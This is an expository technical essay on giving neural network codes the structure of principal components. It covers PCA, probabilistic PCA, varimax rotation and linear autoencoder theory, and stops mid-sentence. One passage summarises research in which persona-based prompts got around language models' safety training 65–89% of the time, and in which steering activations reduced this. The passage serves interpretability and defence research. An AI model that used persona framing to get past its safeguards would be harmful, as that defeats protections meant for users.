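# Imposing principal-component structure on neural network representations to make them interpretable

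## Principal components, encoders and the argument for joining them

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical method for replacing many correlated measurements with a few new variables. Each new variable is a weighted sum of the original ones. PCA chooses the weights so that the first new variable has the largest possible variance, and each later one has the largest possible variance while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Karl Pearson described the method in 1901 and Harold Hotelling in 1933. Researchers in fields as different as palaeontology and meteorology still use it, mostly to find out what varies in a dataset.

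Neural networks also compress data, far more flexibly than PCA, but they come without an explanation of what their internal numbers mean. In *A PCA-like Autoencoder*, Ladjal, Newson and Pham (2019) argued that PCA is much easier to interpret than a neural network because its axes are orthogonal and ordered by how much the data vary along them. Ideally, then, one would train a network whose internal numbers have the same properties. This was an early explicit statement of a hope that many others have shared. Whether people can interpret such a network depends on several separate claims, which take some vocabulary to state exactly.

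### Encoders, decoders and the bottleneck

An encoder is a function, here a neural network, that maps an input x to a code z, a list of numbers. A decoder maps the code back to the space of inputs. An autoencoder is the pair, trained together so that the output resembles the input. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *PCAE*, write the encoder as a map E from p dimensions to d and the decoder as a map D from d dimensions back to p. Training minimises the reconstruction loss, which is the mean squared error over n examples:

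L_recon = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − D(E(xᵢ))‖²

A small greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels has p = 4,096, while d might be 2 or 3. The layer that holds the code is then a bottleneck, so the network cannot copy the whole image through it and has to keep whatever helps most in redrawing the image. The space of codes is also called the latent space.

This loss has no term for the form of the code. Suppose an autoencoder's encoder outputs g(z) instead of z, where g is any invertible function, and the decoder first undoes g. The reconstructions and the loss stay the same, but each coordinate of the code may now stand for something else. There is therefore no reason to expect a given coordinate to have a stable meaning. Schreiber, Berry and Ahmed (2026) object in *Orthogonal Dendritic Intrinsic Networks* that the directions in an ordinary autoencoder's code vary unpredictably from one training run to the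 next.

### Covariance, loadings and scores

PCA has much less of this freedom. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, derive it in a few lines. Centre the data, so that every variable has mean zero, and compute the covariance matrix S, which has the variances of the variables on its diagonal and their covariances elsewhere. For a vector of weights a, the weighted sum aᵀx has variance aᵀSa. Longer vectors give larger variances without limit, so the problem needs a constraint, and the usual one is that a has length 1. Maximising under that constraint leads to the equation

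Sa = λa

which means that a is an eigenvector of S, a direction that S stretches without turning. Its eigenvalue λ is the variance along that direction, since aᵀSa = λaᵀa = λ. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the first principal component, the next largest gives the second, and so on. (Jolliffe and Cadima themselves reserve the name for the new variable and not the eigenvector, but the other usage is common in machine learning.) The entries of the eigenvector are the loadings. They fix the component's direction in input space. The value aᵀx for a particular data point is that point's score.

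The variances of all the components add up to the total variance of the original variables, which is the sum of the diagonal entries of S. The share of variance that a component explains is its eigenvalue divided by this total.

A small case shows all of it. Let two variables have the covariance matrix

S = [[2.5, 1.5], [1.5, 2.5]]

Multiplying S by (1, 1) gives (4, 4), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1). The eigenvalues are therefore 4 and 1, and the unit-length eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The total variance is 5, so the first component accounts for 80% of it and the second for 20%. The first component can be described as the overall level of the two variables, and the second as the difference between them.

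The data point (3, 1) has scores 4/√2 ≈ 2.83 and 2/√2 ≈ 1.41. If we keep only the first score and multiply it by its loadings, we get (2, 2), which differs from the original by (1, −1). The squared error averaged over the whole dataset is 1, the eigenvalue of the component we dropped. PCA is thus already a linear encoder, which computes the scores, and a linear decoder, which multiplies them by the loadings. No other linear projection to one dimension has a smaller average squared error. PCA is also incremental, since the best two-dimensional description contains the best one-dimensional description and adds an axis to it.

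Even then, the data do not determine the components completely. The sign of each component is arbitrary, because −a solves the equation whenever a does. If two eigenvalues are equal, any pair of perpendicular directions in their plane works equally well.

### Orthogonal, uncorrelated, independent

Papers that join PCA to neural networks often use these three words as if they were interchangeable. They name different properties.

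Two loading vectors are orthogonal if they meet at a right angle, regardless of how the data are distributed. In the example, the original axes (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but the data's coordinates along them have a covariance of 1.5.

Scores are uncorrelated when their covariance is zero, which can happen even when their directions are not orthogonal. For example, x₁ and 3x₁ − 5x₂ have covariance 3 × 2.5 − 5 × 1.5 = 0, although their directions, (1, 0) and (3, −5), are not orthogonal. Principal components have both orthogonal loadings and uncorrelated scores. Any full set of directions with both properties must consist of eigenvectors of S.

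Independence is a much stronger condition, which requires that one score give no information about the other. Suppose the data lie on an ellipse, with scores √8·cos θ and √2·sin θ for an angle θ drawn uniformly at random. The variances are 4 and 1 and the covariance is zero, so the covariance matrix is the same S as before and PCA returns the same components with the same percentages. But the first score determines the second up to its sign.

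Uncorrelated scores must be independent if they are jointly Gaussian. With variances 4 and 1 and zero covariance, the joint density is proportional to exp(−s₁²/8) × exp(−s₂²/2), and the scores are independent because it splits into a factor for each. Each score being Gaussian on its own is not enough. Suppose s₁ is Gaussian with variance 4, and s₂ is half of s₁ with its sign decided by a coin toss. Each score is then Gaussian and the two are uncorrelated, but the size of one determines the size of the other.

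Several papers treat uncorrelated components as if they were independent. Ladjal and colleagues add a loss term that reduces the covariance between coordinates, and call the resulting components statistically independent. Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-VAE*, say that PCA's orthogonal directions capture statistically independent parts of the variance. Schreiber and colleagues similarly equate the two properties. Their "orthogonality loss" actually acts on the scores, penalising the products of different code coordinates summed over the data, which decorrelates the coordinates if they have mean zero. The difference between uncorrelated and independent components matters when reading a code one axis at a time. On the ellipse above, each score can take its largest value, but both cannot do so together, so varying the two coordinates freely soon gives the decoder a code that no real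 input produces.

### Where the Gaussian comes from

None of the derivation above assumed a normal distribution. Jolliffe and Cadima are explicit that PCA, as a descriptive tool, needs no distributional assumptions. The Gaussian scores that many later methods treat as part of the package come from Tipping and Bishop (1999), in *Probabilistic principal component analysis*, who observed that PCA had no probability model behind it and supplied one. In their model, nature generates each data point x from a hidden code z:

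x = Wz + μ + ε, with z ~ N(0, I) and ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here z has q independent standard normal coordinates, the matrix W maps them into the data space, μ is the mean, and ε is noise with equal variance σ² in every direction. Therefore x is Gaussian, with covariance WWᵀ + σ²I.

Tipping and Bishop proved which parameters make the observed data most likely. The best σ² is the average of the discarded eigenvalues, and the best W is

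W = U(Λ − σ²I)^½ R

where the columns of U are the first q principal components, Λ holds their eigenvalues on its diagonal, and R is an arbitrary rotation. With q = 1 in the running example, the single discarded eigenvalue gives σ² = 1, and W is √3 times (1, 1)/√2, or about (1.22, 1.22). Then WWᵀ has 1.5 in every entry, and adding the identity matrix returns S exactly. For the data point (3, 1) the model's expected code is about 1.22, which W maps to (1.5, 1.5). Plain PCA gave (2, 2). The Gaussian assumption pulls codes toward the centre, and the pull vanishes as σ² goes to zero, where the model's projection becomes that of ordinary PCA.

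A standard normal distribution in several dimensions is unchanged by rotation, so if W fits the data, WR fits them equally well for any rotation R. The likelihood therefore determines the subspace the codes describe but not the axes within it. Tipping and Bishop recover the principal axes with a further step, an eigendecomposition of WᵀW. The ordering by variance comes from W, since every coordinate of the hidden code z has variance 1. Tipping and Bishop also remark that their purpose in applying the model had generally not been explanatory. They wanted a density model that handles missing values and can be combined into mixtures.

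### Three ways to prefer one code over another

The reconstruction loss does not determine the form of the code, so a PCA-like form has to come from something else. A structure prior is a preference for codes of a certain form, and designers can build it into the loss, a probability distribution or the network's architecture.

When the structure is imposed through a loss term, training minimises L_recon + λP, where P is small when the code has the desired form. Ladjal and colleagues use the covariance between coordinates for P, and Zhan and colleagues penalise variance more heavily in later coordinates than in earlier ones. Among networks that reconstruct equally well, training favours the one with the smallest P. A larger weight λ also sacrifices some reconstruction accuracy. Because the constraint is soft, P usually ends up small but not zero.

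A distribution works through a stated assumption about where codes come from. The variational autoencoder is the standard case. Its encoder outputs a small Gaussian cloud for each input in place of a point, and its training objective penalises the cloud's divergence from a fixed prior, typically N(0, I). Probabilistic PCA shows how close this is to a loss term. Up to constants, the negative logarithm of its joint density is

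‖x − Wz − μ‖²/(2σ²) + ‖z‖²/2

which is a squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on long codes. The assumption of Gaussian codes has become a term in a sum, with the noise variance as its weight.

An architectural constraint restricts what the network can compute. Lu and colleagues put a PCA layer between encoder and decoder, so that the decoder receives only a projection onto orthonormal directions. Schreiber and colleagues make the decoder reconstruct the input from the first coordinate alone, then from the first two, and so on, and call this an implicit structural prior. An architectural constraint can hold exactly, without a penalty weight to tune, but only at the layer where the designer imposes it. The directions in Lu and colleagues' layer are orthogonal in the encoder's feature space, and those features are a nonlinear function of the pixels.

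### The argument under test

With these terms, the case for PCA-like codes comes down to four premises:

1. Principal components are readable. A person can look at the loadings and say what a component stands for.
2. Training or design can give a nonlinear encoder the properties that principal components have.
3. The axes of the resulting code match factors that people would name.
4. What works on small networks and simple data carries over to large models.

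Schreiber and colleagues call orthogonality and ordering by variance crucial for interpretability. *PCAAE* (2020), a successor to the 2019 method, likewise aims for components that are independent and ordered by decreasing importance. Proponents tend to treat it as obvious that these properties make a representation readable, though each premise of the argument could fail while the others hold.

Some principal components are easy to interpret. In their review, Jolliffe and Cadima analysed nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth from *Kuehneotherium*, an early mammal. The first component explains 78.8% of the variance and represents overall size, since its loadings all have the same sign. The second explains 16.7% and describes shape, contrasting length with height and width. However, they warn that components often become difficult to interpret when there are many variables.

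These properties are hard to transfer to a nonlinear encoder because some of them change meaning. A loading is a fixed direction in input space only if the decoder is linear. With a nonlinear decoder, the same step along a coordinate can change the image differently depending on the starting point. Variance also loses its meaning, because the encoder can stretch a coordinate and the decoder can shrink it back. Zhan and colleagues therefore add a loss term that preserves distances.

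The 2019 experiments by Ladjal and colleagues gave mixed evidence on whether the learned coordinates match factors people can name. On images of ellipses that varied in their two axis lengths, an ordinary autoencoder mixed the two attributes. Their method learned one coordinate for the ellipse's area and another for the ratio of its axes, which are easy to name but are not the parameters that generated the images. The same method failed on disks of varying radius and grey level. One coordinate followed the radius fairly well, but the other mixed radius with grey level, even though the researchers had sampled the two independently. They had also set the number of coordinates to the number of parameters, which is unknown for photographs. Lu and colleagues report axes for pose, lighting and gender cues in pictures of faces, but their dataset had no attribute labels, and their scores measure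 how well the network reconstructs a face, not whether each axis matches the attribute it is named after.

These experiments provide little evidence about large models. The ellipse codes had two or three coordinates, and the face experiments used 30,000 portraits, whereas the activations of a large language model have thousands of coordinates. Sparse autoencoders, a common tool for interpreting those activations, are based on the idea that a model stores more features than it has dimensions. If so, the features cannot all be orthogonal.

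## Are principal components themselves readable?

An analyst who calls the first principal component of a set of fossil teeth "size" cannot check that name against the process that shaped the teeth. An analyst can check such a name on constructed data, because whoever builds the data knows the causes.

### Components that mix causes

Suppose two independent causes, s₁ and s₂, each with variance 1, act on two measurements. One cause acts along (1, 0), so it affects only the first measurement. The other acts along (0.6, 0.8) and affects both. Then x₁ = s₁ + 0.6s₂ and x₂ = 0.8s₂, and the covariance matrix is

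S = [[1.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]]

Its eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4, with eigenvectors (2, 1)/√5 and (1, −2)/√5. The first component accounts for 80% of the variance and lies exactly halfway between the directions of the two causes, about 27 degrees from each. Written in terms of the causes, the two scores are

2(s₁ + s₂)/√5 and (s₁ − s₂)/√5

One component is the sum of the causes and the other is their difference. The loadings of the first all have the same sign, so an analyst would probably call it the overall level and call the second a contrast, much as Jolliffe and Cadima interpret the components of their tooth data as size and shape. Their interpretation may well be right, but the pattern of loadings is not enough to establish it, because the same pattern appears here even though no cause corresponds to an overall level.

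The mismatch arises because PCA requires orthogonal components, while the two causes act along directions only 53 degrees apart. PCA recovers both causes only if their directions are perpendicular and their variances differ. When one cause dominates, though, the leading component can be readable even if later ones are not. If s₁ has variance 9 instead of 1, the first component lies within about 3 degrees of (1, 0), so reading it as the first cause is nearly correct. But the second component must be perpendicular to the first, which leaves it 40 degrees away from the second cause.

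PCA also uses only the covariances of the data. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, illustrate this with three datasets that have the same principal components: a Gaussian cloud, a mixture of Gaussians, and the outline of a dinosaur drawn with one continuous line.

### Axes that move with the sample

Exactly equal eigenvalues, which leave the axes arbitrary, are rare in real data. Nearly equal eigenvalues cause almost the same problem, because covariances estimated from a finite sample are never exact, and small errors in them can rotate the axes a lot.

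The closer a principal component's eigenvalue is to its neighbours', the less reliable its estimated direction. For example, if two uncorrelated variables have variances 1.05 and 0.95, the true components are the original axes. In a sample of 100 points, the measured covariance typically differs from zero by about 0.1, which rotates the estimated components by about 32 degrees. If the variances are 1.6 and 0.4 instead, a typical error rotates them by only about 4 degrees.

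Climate scientists often meet this problem because they can run the same simulation many times from slightly different starting conditions and compare the components. Shields, DeSantis and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and alternatives to empirical orthogonal functions for earth system data*, looked at two pressure patterns over the southern hemisphere whose explained variance differs by only one percentage point. In a public archive of simulations, the two patterns switched order as second and third component in 54% of cases for one climate model, in 90% for another and never for a third model. Shields and colleagues warn that the exact percentages depend heavily on which runs are sampled. Still, a researcher who labelled "component 2" once and reused the label for every run would often be describing the wrong pattern.

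They also recomputed the components of North Atlantic pressure in successive 100-year windows between 1850 and 2100, for three runs of one model. In every run, at least 88% of the correlations between windows were above 0.8 for the leading component, the North Atlantic Oscillation, compared with 30% to 44% for the third component.

### Waves that are not in the data

A well-separated component can mislead too. When neighbouring measurements are similar, as they are in most series over time and most maps, PCA tends to return components shaped like waves, even if nothing in the data oscillates.

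A small case shows why. Put eight positions on a ring, draw an independent random number for each, and let every measurement be a scaled average of the number at its position and the next one. Each measurement then has variance 1, a covariance of 0.5 with its two neighbours, and zero covariance with the rest. Now multiply the covariance matrix by a wave whose value at position k is cos(ωk), where ω is chosen so that a whole number of waves fits the ring. Position j receives

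cos(ωj) + 0.5·cos(ω(j−1)) + 0.5·cos(ω(j+1)) = (1 + cos ω)·cos(ωj)

Multiplying a wave of frequency ω by the covariance matrix gives the same wave scaled by 1 + cos ω, so the wave is an eigenvector. The flat pattern, with ω = 0, has the largest eigenvalue, 2. The next two eigenvectors are single waves around the ring, each with eigenvalue 1.71 and 21% of the total variance. Faster waves have smaller eigenvalues. The data are only smoothed noise, and because the two single waves have equal eigenvalues, even the positions of their peaks are arbitrary.

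The argument requires only that the covariance between two positions depend on the distance between them. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derives a corresponding result for physical systems on a grid with this symmetry. The principal components correspond to the grid's Fourier waves, and the eigenvalues to the strength of each wave in the sampled configurations. When the data are smooth, the low-frequency waves are strongest, so they come first.

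Small delays have a similar effect. Suppose that many neurons respond with the same bell-shaped signal z(t), each with its own strength aᵢ, but that neuron i is out of step by a small time τᵢ. Then, as *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* explains, its response is approximately

aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t)

The delays produce a second component where there would otherwise be only one. It is shaped like the slope of the bell, positive and then negative. An experimenter could mistake it for a separate signal in the brain, though it reflects only imperfect timing. In recordings from a working-memory task, the second and third components related to the animal's decision closely resembled the first and second derivatives of the leading one. Maxwell Shinn examined such effects in a 2023 paper on "phantom oscillations". In a commentary on the paper, Dyer and Kording point out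 that these effects can make very different datasets yield similar components, so it is hard to attribute a specific meaning to any of them.

The best-known dispute over such patterns is in population genetics. Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and his colleagues mapped the principal components of human genetic variation across Europe and interpreted the gradients as traces of ancient expansions, such as the spread of farming. According to the review *Simulation of Molecular Data under Diverse Evolutionary Scenarios*, Novembre and Stephens later showed that similar gradients can arise without any expansion if people tend to be genetically closer to those who live nearby. François and colleagues then simulated the spread of farmers across Europe and found that an expansion often produces a gradient perpendicular to its direction of travel, so even when an expansion did take place, the map can suggest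 the wrong direction.

*Principal Component Analyses (PCA)-based findings in population genetic studies are highly biased* criticises the method of the same work, in which Cavalli-Sforza's group explained six components by historical expansions without comparing them with what chance would produce. Robert Sokal and his colleagues had found apparent geographic trends in spatially random data. Cavalli-Sforza's group replied that Sokal's sampling scheme was extremely irregular. Some of the distortion can be corrected. In *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012) combined probabilistic PCA with a model of how genetic similarity falls off with distance, to separate the periodic shapes from broader population structure. But this correction requires the analyst to know beforehand which feature of the data produces the artefact.

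### Rotating before naming

Psychologists concluded early on that the principal axes were often the wrong ones to name. Louis Thurstone, who developed multiple factor analysis in the 1930s, wanted each coordinate to stand for a scientifically meaningful category. He looked for what he called simple structure, in which each factor matters for only a few items and has weights close to zero on most others. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, give the example of an exam. Two principal components may summarise the students' answers well, but an analyst might have to rotate the axes to recognise one as linguistic ability and the other as mathematical ability. The rotated axes span the same plane, so the summary fits the data equally well.

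Henry Kaiser's varimax, published in 1958, is the most popular way to choose the rotation. It takes the component scores, rescaled to equal variance, and looks for the rotation that maximises

v = Σ over axes of [mean of (score⁴) − (mean of score²)²]

which is the variance of the squared scores, added up over the axes. The sum is large when each axis has a few big scores and many near zero.

Applied to the two mixed causes, varimax can undo what PCA did. Rescaled to unit variance, the component scores are (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2, and a turn of 45 degrees gives back s₁ and s₂. Whether varimax makes that turn depends on the shape of the distributions. Let both causes have mean zero and kurtosis κ, which for a variable with variance 1 is the average of its fourth power. At an angle θ from the causes, the fourth-power terms add up to

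2κ − (κ − 3)·sin²(2θ)

and the other terms do not depend on θ. A Gaussian has κ = 3, so the sum is 6 at every angle and there is nothing to choose between them. For the heavier-tailed Laplace distribution κ is 6. The sum is then 12 at the true causes and 9 at the principal components, and varimax finds the causes. For uniformly distributed causes κ is 1.8, the maximum is at 45 degrees, and varimax keeps the mixtures.

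This dependence on shape resolves an old dispute. In 1956, T. W. Anderson and Herman Rubin proved that all rotations fit equally well under a Gaussian factor model. Statistics textbooks have repeated the objection ever since, usually while noting that rotation helps interpretation in practice. Rohe and Zeng explain why both can be true. By a theorem of James Clerk Maxwell, the Gaussian is the only distribution of independent variables that is unchanged by every rotation. Rohe and Zeng prove that if the factors are independent and have heavier tails than a Gaussian, varimax applied to the principal components estimates each factor, up to its sign. They also show that any variable that equals zero more than five-sixths of the time has heavy tails in this sense. So when Thurstone looked for many zeros, he was unknowingly checking the condition under which his rotation had a right answer.

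They demonstrate the method on 300,000 *New York Times* articles, using data on which of 102,660 words each article contains. Plotting the articles' scores on one principal component against their scores on another shows streaks radiating from the centre at odd angles. After varimax, the streaks lie along the axes, so an article with a high score on one axis mostly has scores near zero on the others.

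The proof assumes independent factors, which is a strong assumption for factors like linguistic and mathematical ability. In *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, Han and Zhang (2022) consider cases where the scores come close to Gaussian or the number of factors grows with the data. They derive conditions under which varimax works and others under which it fails, but leave the exact boundary between them open.

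In the constructed example, rotation made the axes readable but removed orthogonal loadings and the ranking by variance, the two properties that Schreiber and colleagues call crucial for interpretability. The recovered causes act along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which are not perpendicular, and they contribute equally to the total variance, so they cannot be ranked by it. Shields and colleagues list the loss of orthogonality as a drawback of rotated components in climate science. They add that the choice of rotation is subjective and that the patterns still depend on where the analyst draws the edge of the map.

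### Leading components with a tested reading

Some components have a clear meaning that researchers have checked against other evidence. In *The Genetic Structure of the Swedish Population*, the first component follows a north–south gradient. Latitude, which was not an input to the PCA, accounts for 54% of the component's variance (R² = 0.54), and adding longitude raises that by less than one percentage point. McVean (2009), in *A Genealogical Interpretation of Principal Components Analysis*, shows that the positions of genetic samples along the components follow directly from the average time since each pair of genomes last shared an ancestor. These results support reading the axis as a description of who is related to whom, but they do not identify one history, because migration, isolation and admixture all change those average times.

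A more recent success comes from language models. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 characters, from reviewer to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each role. Another model discarded answers that did not express the role. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations (the numbers inside the network) over the remaining answers. They then ran PCA on the resulting 377 to 463 averages per model.

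The first component runs from fantastical characters such as bards and leviathans to roles such as evaluator and consultant. The roles have almost the same positions along it in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. When the models answered in their usual role of helpful assistant, their average activation was near one end of this component, 3% of the way in from the most extreme role. On the next nine components, it was between 27% and 50% of the way in. Repeating the procedure with 240 character traits instead of roles gave a similar first component, with "conscientious" and "methodical" at one end and "flippant" and "bitter" at the other.

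Lu, Gallagher and colleagues then tested this interpretation by changing the activations while the models were writing. They added multiples of an "Assistant Axis", which they defined as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over the roles. Pushing away from the assistant end made the models more likely to claim a human past or an invented name. Pushing toward it significantly reduced harmful answers to prompts that use a persona to get around safety training. Without the intervention, those prompts worked 65% to 89% of the time. These results are much stronger evidence than a list of characters at either end of an axis, though the Assistant Axis is not exactly the first component. The cosine between the two is above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model, which is very high for vectors with thousands of coordinates but still allows an angle of nearly 45 degrees.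 When they repeated the interventions with the component itself, it worked about as well as the Assistant Axis.

The later components are less clear. The second seems to contrast collective with individual characters in two of the models and informal with systematic ones in the third. The researchers put question marks after their own labels for the third component. The choice of data also made the first component easier to interpret, because averaging over many answers removes most of the content specific to any one answer, and the roles were chosen to differ in character. On ordinary conversations, the components from this analysis account for only 19% to 34% of the variance in activations. For work on other models, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues recommend computing the difference from the default assistant directly, because the first component may not have the same meaning there.

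## What makes a linear autoencoder find the principal axes

The simplest network that could produce principal components is an autoencoder with no nonlinear steps. Its encoder is a matrix E, which turns an input x into a code z = Ex, and its decoder is a matrix D, which turns the code into the reconstruction DEx. PCA also has this form. Training the autoencoder on squared error finds the same subspace as PCA, but the axes within that subspace are arbitrary.

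### The right plane, arbitrary axes

Bourlard and Kamp in 1988, and Baldi and Hornik in 1989, worked out what this training can find. As Zhan and colleagues restate the result, the squared error is as small as possible exactly when

E = QUᵀ and D = UQ⁻¹

where the columns of U are the first d principal components and Q is any invertible d × d matrix. The product DE is then UQ⁻¹QUᵀ = UUᵀ, so Q cancels. Every choice of Q gives the same reconstructions, namely the projections of the data onto the subspace that the components span.

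With one code coordinate, Q is a single number, and the network does find the first principal axis, up to its scale and sign. The problem starts with two coordinates. In the running example with eigenvalues 4 and 1, call the components u₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and u₂ = (1, −1)/√2, and their scores s₁ and s₂. (Two coordinates for two measurements compress nothing, so the minimum error is zero. With more measurements it would be the sum of the discarded eigenvalues, again for every Q.)

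With Q = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], the reconstruction is perfect, and the first code coordinate is s₁ + s₂ = √2·x₁, a rescaled copy of the first measurement. But the first column of the decoder is (1, 1)/√2, so raising this coordinate raises both measurements equally. An analyst would name the coordinate after the first measurement if they looked at the encoder, but would call it the overall level if they looked at the decoder.

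A better optimiser would not help, because these solutions are all global minima and there are no other local minima. Which Q the network reaches depends on its random starting weights. In an experiment in *Eliminating the Invariance on the Loss Landscape of Linear Autoencoders* (Oftadeh, Shen and colleagues, 2020), no decoder column lined up with a principal direction at any point in training. Adding layers does not remove the ambiguity either, because an invertible matrix and its inverse can be inserted between any two neighbouring layers of a linear network without changing its output (*Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, 2026).

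### What weight decay adds

Weight decay is a routine addition to the loss that keeps weights small. Here it adds c(‖E‖² + ‖D‖²), where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries and c sets the strength. For the solutions above, the sum in brackets equals ‖Q‖² + ‖Q⁻¹‖². If Q stretches space by factors q₁, …, q_d along perpendicular directions, that is

Σᵢ (qᵢ² + 1/qᵢ²)

Each term is smallest when qᵢ = 1, so the sum is smallest when Q neither stretches nor shrinks any direction, which makes it a rotation or a reflection. The Q in the example gives 3 + 3 = 6, while every rotation gives 4. Weight decay therefore rules out that Q, but it cannot distinguish one rotation from another.

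This shortcut ignores the interaction between the penalty and the reconstruction error. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) gives the full proof, which shows that the encoder becomes the transpose of the decoder and that the network shrinks what it reproduces. If the squared error is averaged over the data, the network reproduces a component with eigenvalue λ at 1 − c/λ of its true size, and drops it if c exceeds λ. With c = 0.5, the example network keeps 87.5% of the first component and 50% of the second. Because the components shrink by different amounts, an analyst can recover them after training from a singular value decomposition of the decoder, much as Tipping and Bishop recover the axes of probabilistic PCA. The code coordinates are still an arbitrary rotation of the principal ones.

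In 2018 Plaut reported, with a theorem, that this decomposition recovers the principal directions from a trained linear autoencoder. The freedom in Q should make that impossible, so Kunin and colleagues looked at the code and found that it used weight decay. The theorem did not hold up in their correspondence with Plaut. The recovery came from weight decay, a common training setting, rather than from the autoencoder itself. In their own test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the decoder's singular vectors matched the principal directions only when the penalty applied to the encoder and decoder separately, because a penalty on the product DE leaves Q free.

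Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020) remove the remaining rotation in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* by giving each coordinate its own decay strength, c₁ < c₂ < …, all below the smallest eigenvalue the code retains. The total penalty is then lowest when the high-variance components occupy the lightly penalised coordinates. They prove that at every minimum each coordinate holds one principal component, in order, with only its sign undetermined.

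The preference for the right axes can be very weak, though. With c₁ = 0.2 and c₂ = 0.4, the best network in the example has a loss of 1.03. Rotating its code by an angle θ doesn't change the reconstructions and raises the loss by only 0.14·sin²θ. A network with all its weights at zero has a loss of 5, so almost all of the improvement comes from finding the plane. Stronger decay would strengthen the preference, but it would also shrink the second component further.

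### Reconstructing from part of the code

Oftadeh and colleagues change the reconstruction loss to the sum L₁ + L₂ + … + L_d, where L_k is the squared error when the decoder receives only the first k coordinates and zeros for the rest.

In the running example, let the first loading be a unit vector at angle θ from u₁, let the second be perpendicular to it, and let the encoder be the transpose of the decoder. With both coordinates the reconstruction is perfect, so L₂ = 0 at every angle. The first coordinate alone captures a variance of 4cos²θ + sin²θ out of a total of 5, which leaves

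L₁ = 5 − 4cos²θ − sin²θ = 1 + 3 sin²θ

This error is smallest at θ = 0°, where the first loading is the first principal component and the error equals the discarded eigenvalue, 1. (θ = 180° gives the same axis with its sign reversed.) At 45°, the first coordinate is one of the original measurements and the error is 2.5. At 90°, the two components have swapped places and the error is 4. The loss therefore changes by 3 over a quarter turn, compared with 0.14 in the weight-decay example.

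Because PCA is incremental, a single network can minimise every L_k at once. The axes also become perpendicular without a separate constraint. Once L₁ is at its minimum, the first row of the encoder and the first column of the decoder both lie along u₁. A perfect reconstruction from two coordinates then requires the decoder's second column to be perpendicular to u₁.

Oftadeh and colleagues prove that all local minima of the summed loss are global, and that the rotated solutions of plain squared error become saddle points, from which the loss can still fall. Their solutions are D = UG and E = G⁻¹Uᵀ for any diagonal matrix G with nonzero diagonal entries, so the scale of each coordinate remains arbitrary, as does its sign. For example, the network can double a coordinate if the decoder halves the matching column, so the second coordinate may have a larger variance than the first. An analyst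 who wants to rank the coordinates by variance first has to rescale the decoder's columns to length 1. Forcing those columns to be orthonormal during training removes the ambiguity in scale, as *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) recounts for nested dropout, a related method that cuts the code at a random point during training.

On MNIST, Oftadeh and colleagues trained two networks with 100 coordinates each, one on the summed loss and one as an ordinary autoencoder, then reconstructed the digits from only the first ten decoder columns. The network trained on the summed loss gave consistently better images because its first ten columns were the leading components. In the ordinary autoencoder, no ten columns were more important than any others.

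### Decorrelation and whitening

Another approach is to fix the geometry of the loadings and then put a condition on the scores. Orthonormal loadings are not enough by themselves. Möller (2020), in *Derivation of Symmetric PCA Learning Rules from a Novel Objective Function*, starts from the problem of maximising the summed variance of the scores under that constraint. With one axis, the answer is the first principal component. With two axes in the running example, the sum is

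(4cos²θ + sin²θ) + (4sin²θ + cos²θ) = 5

at every angle, so maximising it decides nothing.

Requiring the two scores to be uncorrelated determines the axes. Rotating the axes by θ from the principal components gives the scores a covariance of −(3/2)·sin 2θ, which is zero only when each axis lies along a principal component. The factor of 3 is the difference between the eigenvalues. If they were equal, the scores would be uncorrelated at every angle, and the requirement would not determine the axes.

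Decorrelation does not put the components in order. Zhan and colleagues order them with a variance penalty, γ₁Var(z₁) + γ₂Var(z₂) + …, whose weights increase. In the example, the penalty equals a constant plus 3(γ₂ − γ₁)·sin²θ, which again has its minimum at θ = 0. They prove that, with orthonormal loadings, the minimum always consists of the principal components in order. Without that constraint, the encoder could lower the penalty by shrinking all the scores.

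Whitening undoes what decorrelation achieved, because a whitened code stays white under any rotation. Whitening rescales the principal scores so that each has variance 1, which in the example gives s₁/2 and s₂. The covariance matrix of the whitened code is therefore the identity matrix I, and a rotation R turns it into RIRᵀ = I.

For instance, turning the whitened scores by 45 degrees gives these two coordinates:

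0.75x₁ − 0.25x₂ and 0.25x₁ − 0.75x₂

Each has variance 1 and their covariance is zero. One now depends mostly on the first measurement and the other mostly on the second, whereas before the turn they were the overall level and the difference. PCA tells its axes apart by their variances, and whitening makes those variances equal. (The encoder's directions also stop being perpendicular. These two meet at about 53 degrees.)

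A loss term that measures only how far the code's covariance matrix is from the identity therefore has the same value for every rotation of the code, so something else must determine the rotation. Varimax uses the shape of the distributions. Independent component analysis (ICA), which *σ-PCA* (2023) contrasts with whitening, searches for coordinates that are independent as well as uncorrelated. The summed loss of Oftadeh and colleagues can also determine the rotation. It leaves the scale of each coordinate free, so a network can give every coordinate variance 1 and still align its axes with the principal components.

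### Why the axes arrive late

All these results describe the minimum of a loss, but not how long training takes to reach it. Bao and colleagues found that it can take very long. Their networks quickly learned the right subspace, then rotated slowly toward the right axes. They picture the loss as a narrow, nearly circular valley with steep walls and an almost flat floor, because leaving the subspace spoils the reconstruction while rotating within it barely changes the loss.

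Gradient descent has to take steps small enough for the steepest direction, which makes progress along the flattest one slow. The usual measure of this problem is the condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature at the minimum to the smallest. For a code with d coordinates and eigenvalues λ₁ > … > λ_d, Bao and colleagues show that unequal weight decay gives a condition number of at least

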